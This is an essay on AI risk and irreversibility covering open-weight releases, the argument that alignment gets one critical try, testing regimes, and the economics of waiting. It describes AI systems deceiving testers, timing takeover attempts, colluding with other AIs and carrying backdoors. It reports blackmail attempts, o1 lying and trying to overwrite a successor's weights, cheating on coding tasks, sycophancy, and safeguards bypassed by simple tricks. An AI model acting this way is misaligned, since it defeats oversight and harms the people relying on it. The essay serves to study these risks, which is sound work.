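Finding software flaws before attackers do mostly requires having a more capable model than they have. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model generally. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available. About five months later, Anthropic reported that anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards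 between 64% and 100% of the time.

Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use, and defenders get it first. The number of flaws left when attackers get the same model depends on the length of the delay and the speed of repair:

| Attackers get the model after | Flaws left if defenders fix 30% of the remainder each month | Flaws left if they fix 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
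| 3 months | 343 | 941 |
| 7 months | 82 | 868 |
| 2 years | Fewer than 1 | 616 |

A thief who copies the weights on the first day has a powerful weapon for exploiting existing software flaws. If defenders repair those flaws quickly, the copy will be nearly useless against them two years later, but if repair is slow, it will remain useful for years. New code will also contain new flaws, but defenders can search it with newer models than the thief's.

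Making a biological weapon is different because a better model elsewhere doesn't make people immune to a virus. If a model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through producing a dangerous virus, an old copy of it can do as much harm in ten years as it can today.

If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses a public copy successfully, the chance over 20 years is 1.98%. Publishing the weights six months later lowers that chance only to 1.93%. In the hacking example, fast repair during a seven-month delay removes more than 90% of the flaws.

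Defenders can still reduce the danger from a fixed level of ability, for example by developing a vaccine or making the necessary materials harder to buy. If such a measure halved the yearly chance, the chance over 20 years would fall to about 1%. But these defences have to address the virus or the steps needed to make it, and progress in AI won't provide them unless someone uses it for that purpose. A vaccine must also reach the people who need it.

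### What people gain from open weights

Strict protection has a drawback because open-weight models are useful to many people. AISI lists several benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its work and pay only for computing, and researchers can study the weights to learn how to make models safer.

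Some users value open weights because a release is irreversible. A company that builds its product on a hosted model may have to rebuild the product when the provider changes or withdraws the model, but nobody can withdraw a model the company has already downloaded.

Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long run in a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network as the Claude models. Lower prices help defenders with little money, but they also help attackers.

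Z.ai used the argument about poorer defenders when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company said small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Z.ai added safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That is enough time to find some dangers, but not to fix much of the software the model can attack.

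The safeguards on such models differ greatly from those on closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Stronger refusals would deter casual misuse, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

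### The case for strict protection

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dangerous AI models to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments also need to keep the means of mass killing away from them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *nonproliferation*. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, companies to guard their weights and research, and providers to put strong safeguards on models the public can use.

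They also propose an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They expect such a model to stay available indefinitely, as a published recipe for a biological weapon would. The usual reassurance that the model will soon be out of date doesn't apply, because this harm depends on a fixed level of ability.

However, they don't think companies should try to keep out the most capable governments. That could take years, and companies might have to remove many of their foreign researchers. They write that at most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens. RAND, by contrast, recommends starting work now on defences against these governments. The lower standard makes sense if terrorism is the main fear and a government that steals weights will keep them secret, but it is riskier if that government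 guards its copy badly.

Nonproliferation also requires every developer to keep its weights private. Suppose ten companies each have a model that could help make a biological weapon, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing or publishing its weights. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 40%. Improving security at the best company barely changes this, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement.

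### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI by at most a few months. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they argue, and its main techniques are widely known. A defence that relies only on keeping models scarce could fail after a single breakthrough that made them cheaper to train.

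Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that advanced chips are the equivalent of uranium. Chips are hard to make, and controlling them can slow the training of new models, but this is a weaker obstacle to someone who only wants to run an existing model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models' performance within a year.

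Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that to keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to capable closed ones. It might also decide what researchers can publish. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

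They prefer *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this means paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their systems with AI. In biology, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work no matter where the attacker got the model, and some also work against attackers who don't use AI.

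Resilience takes time, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it. They also expect many poorly defended organisations to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. In the hospital example, seven months of delay help defenders a lot if they fix 30% of flaws each month, but very little if they fix 2%. Protecting weights and building resilience therefore support each other, because delay gives defenders time to fix flaws and faster repair lets them fix more in that time.

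Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from a lag of a few months is also weaker for biological weapons than for hacking. The lag is short because several companies choose to publish their best models. If they all agreed to withhold one dangerous skill, or removed it before publishing, the lag could be much longer. But they would have to keep to the agreement for as long as the skill remained dangerous.

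The release of GLM-5.3's weights partly tested how harmful an open-weight release can be. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that progress in open-weight models made it pointless to argue about restricting Mythos. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, went further, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been published in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. In Lambert's view, releasing Mythos early would have sped up attacks but not created a completely new level of danger.

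Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, including PHP2Shell, but largely stood by the claim. One weakness in the comparison with April is that defenders had already spent months using Mythos to find flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers had received Mythos on the first day, those flaws would still have been unpatched. The delay that Lambert considers unnecessary may therefore partly explain the calm after GLM-5.3's release.

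A calm period would provide even less evidence about the risk of a biological attack. If the chance of a successful attack were 0.1% a year, there would be a 99% chance of ten years without one, and the published weights would still be available after that.

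## Does humanity get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI?

Nobody can recall a published model, but people can still defend themselves against its misuse. After a successful takeover by AI, nobody would be able to respond, so some researchers conclude that humanity gets only one try at *aligning* a superintelligent AI. Aligning such an AI, which would be far more capable than any person, means giving it motivations that make it safe. Several of these researchers' best-known critics agree that people must not fail at this. The dispute is mostly about how likely failure is and how much people can learn beforehand.

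### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, included the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect such an AI to kill everyone. On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to it in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Put together, the two texts argue as follows:

1. At some point, someone will run an AI that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.
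2. If that AI is misaligned, it will kill everyone, so nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods only where a failure would be survivable, which means on AIs that could not win.
4. An AI that can't win is in a different situation from one that can. Good behaviour in safe tests may not continue in the dangerous case, and some problems may first appear there.
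5. When people attempt something new that they understand poorly, their first methods usually fail.
6. The first alignment method to face the dangerous case will therefore probably fail, and nobody will get to try another.

Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because even a thief has good reason to return the ten. Similarly, an AI that wants power but can't yet take it does best to behave as a trustworthy AI would. Better tests can't fully remove the difference between being tested and being able to take power, since a test that gave the AI a real chance to kill everyone would be unsafe.

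Deception also limits which other problems people can see in advance. Suppose superintelligent AI brings 20 alignment problems, and the tenth to appear as AIs improve is that the AIs hide their true aims. The remaining ten problems would then first appear in AIs that may be hiding those problems. Developers could try to provoke these problems early, but *AGI Ruin* points out that developers would have to predict all of them, reproduce them correctly and find solutions that still work in stronger systems.

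Yudkowsky doesn't deny that there will be many smaller tries along the way. The founder of a shoe company, for example, can improve the shoes after every bad design, but may get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. France applied the lessons of the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. In 1940 Germany invaded through the Ardennes forest, where French planners had expected the terrain to delay an attack until their troops arrived. France could not extend the forts and fight the campaign again.

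The argument that humanity gets only one try doesn't require perfect alignment. In 2022, Yudkowsky would have accepted a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

### Spacecraft beyond reach

Yudkowsky uses NASA's Viking 1 lander to show how a plan to correct a superintelligent AI after switching it on can fail. The lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had built it to receive new software by radio in case something went wrong. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive any instructions, including a fix for the mistake,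 and NASA never regained contact.

For an AI, the equivalents of the antenna include the records that show developers what it is doing, their ability to shut it down, and the training they would use to change it. Developers can recover from many other mistakes as long as these tools work, but a mistake that disables the tools may be permanent. A misaligned AI could also disable them on purpose.

Engineers could have prevented Viking's failure by storing the antenna program where an update couldn't overwrite it, but anything else that broke the radio link would still have put the lander out of reach. Yudkowsky compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but don't make it weigh less. Viking's loss is a good reason to protect the means of correction, though a single case isn't enough to show how often they fail.

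In 1993, NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position, because they understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space.

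### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano argues that researchers can study small-scale versions of the problem and improve their methods by trial and error. Yudkowsky rejects that reading of his argument in his 2026 essay, pointing out that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes but not enough to save Mars Observer.

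Christiano also doubts that developers must align a weak system and hope that the result carries over to a vastly stronger one, because they can keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases. Researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous, and solving it would let them see the later problems and work on them. Those problems hardly matter if researchers fail to solve deception, because everyone dies anyway.

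This is a good reply if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments show that this can be hard to tell, since safety training sometimes made a backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

Christiano is more worried about institutions than about the science. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

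### How likely is failure?

Carlsmith explains in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that any risk to humanity's survival is one where humanity can't fail and try again. The danger depends on how likely failure is as well as on its being final, as with a sip of water that might be poisoned. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in similar enough conditions, as they did with the moon landing.

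Carlsmith adds that the outcome may not depend on the developers' skill. Perhaps ordinary training doesn't produce AIs that scheme for power, in which case even a mediocre developer would avoid that danger. Relying on this without knowing whether it is true would still be a terrifying gamble.

### Many systems before the dangerous one

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, where people can observe and correct problems. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released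 them, then found and fixed problems, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

A gradual increase in an AI's power need not produce a gradual increase in bad behaviour. Suppose an AI will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is at least 90%. While that chance rises from 10% to 89%, the AI behaves well and its developers see nothing wrong. At 90% it acts, and it will probably win. People could learn more before that point if some misaligned AIs are reckless enough to act at 10%, or too clumsy to hide their aims.

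In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer proposes a way to use the middle range. Developers would first build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a human expert 12 months. That AI would help build one that developers can trust with 24-month projects, and so on. Each AI would have to align only a slightly stronger successor, and the AIs' ability to check their successors' work would grow about as fast as the difficulty of checking it.

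Clymer thinks partly aligned AIs may build better-aligned ones, so that early errors shrink. If errors persist instead, a method with a 95% chance of preserving alignment at each step has only a 36% chance of preserving it through 20 steps. A commenter on Clymer's essay objected that people would struggle to start this process, because Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks and cheating in alignment research would be much harder to detect.

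### Catching a misaligned model

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman argues that developers can survive a failure to align a model if they notice it in time. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would check each model with at least half a dozen methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. When they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic had already done something like this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that they cheated on programming tasks, and partly solved the problem by changing the training.

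Repeating this process has a drawback. The models that pass include well-aligned ones, but also any misaligned ones that the tests can't catch. Suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. The value of a pass then depends on how often training goes wrong:

| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
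|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

Passing the same tests is reassuring if attempts at alignment usually work, but nearly worthless as evidence if they almost always fail. A developer that needs nine attempts should therefore be suspicious of the model that finally passes. Bowman thinks thousands of repeats might be safe if the tests are excellent and varied, but even a handful of repeats could be too many if there are only two or three tests.

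Adding tests helps only if they miss misaligned models for different reasons. Six independent tests that each catch half of all misaligned models would together miss only 1.6%. But if 5% of misaligned models can recognise any test and behave well in it, at least 5% will pass every test, however many are added.

Bowman designed the plan for AIs roughly as capable as human experts. He expects it to become less reliable with much stronger AIs, which may be harder to align and may get around the tests in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes the earlier AIs will be doing much of the safety research by then. The plan could give people much better help in preparing for the critical try with a superintelligent AI, but they would still face that try.

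### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, of which he distinguishes four kinds. The last column of the table is not his, but follows from his definitions:

| Kind of advantage | When AIs have it | Is there a single irrecoverable point? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes, when that AI makes its attempt |
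| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to do so | Yes, when the group makes its attempt |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of AIs all sought power within a short period, even separately | Perhaps, if one event sets off many attempts |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Probably no single event; people lose control bit by bit |

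The chance that a single AI could take over will probably rise gradually from model to model, so people may not know when the critical try is happening. Carlsmith thinks they should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over.

That will probably require other AIs, for example to protect computers from a superintelligent hacker. If the AIs guarding the computers joined the hacker, they might succeed, so Carlsmith expects a coordination advantage to be harder to avoid. People could deny AIs private ways to communicate, or rely more on tools that don't pursue goals of their own. Yudkowsky doubts that rival superintelligent AIs would protect people by keeping each other in check, because they could do better by making a deal among themselves that leaves people out.

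Preventing communication doesn't stop AIs from acting at the same time for the same reason. A war could improve many AIs' chances at once, or one AI's rebellion could encourage others to join. If two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they may not have time if the escapes are a few days apart. Over a long period, people can recover from several mistakes, but they may also get used to each small loss of control until they can't reverse the accumulated loss.

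An advantage that AIs have but don't use is still reversible. Aligned AIs will let people take it away, for instance by restricting what the AIs can reach. The danger also doesn't end once people have survived the first critical try. They may go on to build stronger AIs, each of which adds to the total risk. So it would be more accurate to say that humanity must not fail even once than that it gets only one try.

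In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Ryan Greenblatt points out another ambiguity. If people hand safety research over to AIs, the critical try could be the handover as a whole, the first time those AIs could take over by conspiring, or the superintelligence they eventually build.

### When a takeover attempt fails

A misaligned AI may also get only one try at a takeover. If it fails, it reveals its aims and methods, and its developer can shut it down. The attempt uses up the AI's element of surprise, and people may permanently keep what they learn from it.

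An AI that understands this would rather wait until it is stronger, unless waiting is also dangerous. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that developers may change an AI's goals or replace it with a better model. *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that an AI under test may have only a limited time to act before its developers discard it. Such an AI may do best to act early, like the owner of an exploit that will soon stop working.

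Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now. If it waits until next year, it would have a 60% chance, but there is only a 5% chance that its developer will still be running it with the same goals. Waiting gives it a 3% chance overall, so it does better by acting now, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. It has less reason to hurry if it expects its successor to share its goals.

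Failed attempts will tend to come from AIs that are weak, rushed or mistaken about their chances. An AI that can accurately judge when it will win, and can safely wait until then, won't provide this kind of warning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book.

People can also fail to learn from a warning. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, the habit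 of telling users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

People may draw the wrong lesson even from a clear disaster. If a terrorist got past an AI's safeguards and used it to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they need smarter AIs that can't be fooled. People may also do very little in response to a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even after COVID, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction, although laboratory leaks were a known risk.

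A developer that finds the cause can share it with competitors, as Bowman recommends, and test every later model for the same problem. Without such tests, later training may undo the fix. AIs may also learn from the failure, since developers train new models on public text, which would include accounts of how people caught the earlier model. A failed attempt uses up only one AI's chance, so another AI with similar aims can still try later with a better plan.

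The lesson from a failure is most valuable if its cause would also be present in a stronger AI. If a weak AI attempted a takeover because its training rewarded it for seizing resources, correcting that training may make its successors safer. If people caught it only because it was bad at hiding its plans, its successors may hide theirs better.

### Does evidence from weaker AIs carry over?

The one-try argument also depends on how far evidence from weaker AIs applies to stronger ones. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries but expects work on weaker AIs to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with those AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar the AIs are to the dangerous ones. Greenblatt and Marks both consider this a quantitative disagreement, which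 the essay does not settle.

Good behaviour is strong evidence of alignment only if a misaligned AI would find it hard to keep up. Suppose a developer thinks an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be misaligned and waiting for a chance to act on it. Assume also that a trustworthy AI passes every test. If a waiting AI would pass every test too, then even a million passes leave the chance that the AI is waiting at 50%. But if a waiting AI fails one test in 1,000 on average, 1,000 passes in a row reduce that chance to 27%, and 5,000 reduce it to 0.7%.

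Barnett and colleagues object that hidden motives could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence. That is a fair reason not to start at 50%. But people trust the cookies partly because many coworkers have had the chance to poison an office and almost none have. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could take over the world.

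Current models provide some encouraging evidence. Clymer cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would have recorded misalignment that escaped every test.

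But in tests before August 2025, AIs tried to blackmail their operators, and a version of OpenAI's o1 lied and attempted to overwrite the weights of its successor. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that most models that misbehaved like this were pursuing recognisable goals, such as completing a task, rather than a strange long-term aim. He also criticises people who count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but never count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

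Results on safeguards are mixed as well. Some developers have kept their protection against jailbreaks from one model to the next, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Overall, good behaviour seems to carry over fairly well between similar models and situations, with exceptions that developers can't yet predict. None of these models had a real chance of taking over, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it knew it could succeed.

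Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes" and lists five things that make it harder:

- Developers may be unable to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good.
- They may be unable to produce good behaviour even in tests.
- They can't create some of the situations they would like to test.
- The AI may be working against them.
- They don't understand its internal workings.

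Developers also have fewer safe tests to run as AIs improve, because even a conversation with a sufficiently manipulative AI could be dangerous. But they can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can on a person. If a powerful AI behaves well when it has a real chance to seize power, that is meaningful evidence that the method used to align it works, and the AI can help with the next step in alignment.

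Researchers can also make a safe test look like the dangerous case. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen, 2026) describes a way to expose models that only pretend to be aligned. The method trains a model on invented documents to convince it that nobody is overseeing it effectively, which gives it a reason to pursue its real goals. In the calculation above, this would make a waiting AI reveal its misalignment more often, so each pass would be stronger evidence of alignment. But the model has to believe the documents, and the most dangerous AIs may also be the hardest to fool.

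## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

People who wait before taking an irreversible step may find out in time whether it is safe. In 1974 economists worked out, in two separate papers, when that chance to learn is worth the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either develop or leave wild. People who leave a valley wild can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but once they flood it they can't get the old valley back. If they plan as if they will never learn more, they take irreversible steps too readily, even if they don't particularly dislike risk, because they leave out option value, the value of being able to decide later. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

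### Waiting a year for better evidence

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and only the next two years matter. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings $10 million of benefits a year. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does $60 million of harm a year. After one year, tests will show whether it is safe, whether or not it has been published.

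| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$20 million | −$120 million | +$6 million |
| Wait a year, then publish regardless | +$10 million | −$60 million | +$3 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe | +$10 million | 0 | +$9 million |
| Offer it on the developer's own servers now, and withdraw it after a year if it is dangerous | +$20 million | −$60 million | +$12 million |

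A developer who expects to learn nothing by waiting should publish now, because publishing now is worth $6 million and waiting is worth $3 million. If the developer will have the test results in a year, it should wait. Option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is $6 million.

Waiting is better only because publication is irreversible. If the developer can withdraw the model, as in the last row, it does better to start at once and stop if the tests turn out badly.

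The developer must also be likely to learn something by waiting. If the tests catch only half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth $6 million, the same as publishing now. With worse tests, the developer should not wait.

Finally, waiting is justified only if the benefits lost during the delay are small enough. If the first year's benefits were $15 million instead of $10 million, perhaps because no similar model existed yet, publishing now would be worth $10.5 million and waiting still only $9 million. Publishing now is also better if danger is unlikely enough. With first-year benefits of $10 million and a 1% chance of danger, publishing now is worth $18.6 million and waiting $9.9 million.

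### When waiting is irreversible too

Climate economists found that irreversibility can also be a reason not to take precautions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which seems to favour cutting emissions before anyone knows exactly how much harm they do. But a country that replaces its coal plants can't get the money back if warming turns out to be milder than expected. Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), shows that the first effect favours acting early and the second favours waiting. Which is stronger depends on the costs and uncertainties in each case.

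Charles Kolstad, in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), adds that a lasting effect is a reason for caution only if later choices can't make up for it. Suppose a country emits ten units of carbon a year and then learns that it should have emitted three fewer last year. It can make up for this by emitting seven this year. If it should have emitted 15 fewer, it can't easily make up the difference, because it would have to bring this year's emissions below zero.

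Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. But if people can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one private leaves very few extra options open. The argument for waiting is strongest for the first model that can do something dangerous.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A rival might also use the time to gain a permanent lead. In the example above, waiting is worth $3 million more than publishing. If waiting added a 3% chance of a permanent loss of $100 million, that advantage would be gone.

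### Learning by waiting or by using

Two economic models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that makes many industries more productive but may cause a disaster. Society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without one. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to go back to their old technology. In their model, society should therefore adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Faster technical progress can even be a reason for slower adoption, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

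In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. They then learn little by waiting, so it is generally better to adopt faster, find the problems and respond. The argument is stronger if people can stop using AI when they find a serious problem.

Both assumptions are reasonable for some harms. Laboratory tests alone did not reveal how people would come to depend on chatbots, but developers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before any customer uses it. When only use can reveal a harm, a small trial is often better than either waiting or a full release. Suppose the dangerous model in the example would do $120 million of harm a year, and a year of private testing would reveal nothing. Offering the model to everyone on the developer's servers, and withdrawing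 it after a year if necessary, is worth $6 million on average. Starting with a tenth of the customers, and admitting the rest only if all goes well, raises the average to $8.7 million.

A trial doesn't help if the first failure would be final. Some argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI. If so, people can learn by using weaker systems but not by using the one that could take over.

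### Restraint has to be renewed

A developer that decides not to publish can change its mind later, but it can't undo publication, so a single decision to go ahead permanently ends its restraint. Suppose it reconsiders every month and has a 5% chance each time of publishing, perhaps because money is short or a new manager sees things differently. There is then a 46% chance that it will publish within a year and a 71% chance within two years.

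The problem grows with the number of people who could act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten well-meaning developers have the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that releasing it would do more good than harm. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases the model is about 40%, the same as for ten companies that each have a 5% chance of losing their weights.

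The developer that goes ahead is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. So if only one developer favours release, it should take the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, even if they could act without the group's agreement.

If the ten developers agreed to follow a majority vote, at least six would have to make the mistake. The chance of that is about three in a million if their mistakes are independent, but in practice it would be higher because developers read the same research and run similar tests. If one misleading test fools everyone, a vote won't help. Requiring everyone's consent could block useful releases. If each of the ten had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing one, at least one would block it 40% of the time.

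A collective pause requires preparation. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A government that wants this option must decide beforehand who can order a pause and how to check that companies obey. Amodei has suggested new legislation that would let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

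### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic took several steps of this kind without waiting for a law. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident led to the decision and that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to areas such as alignment.

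Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company could delay pretraining further if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A delay that depends on results makes better use of option value than one with a fixed end, provided the company sticks to its standard in January.

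Pretraining itself is reversible, since a developer can delete a model it regrets. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them, and the developer can't undo a theft. It therefore makes sense to finish security against theft before pretraining, even if the developer learns nothing new about the model by waiting. The release pause protects against a different loss, because Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model later but could not take back dangerous answers the model had already given.

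The training delay slows AI down much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

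Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland gives the group's own estimates for two earlier milestones:

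| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The wait applies again to each new model, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. It doesn't exceed it by much because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are medians from a quantitative model with very wide uncertainty, but they are far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

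*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

This is a fair criticism of the waiting period as a way to gain time, but the work done in those six weeks may still be useful. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 person-years of work. If that work makes the weights hard to steal or uncovers a flaw in the company's alignment methods, the benefit could last much longer than three days. If it fails, Anthropic will have gained very little. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining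 and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

### Is delay a consumable?

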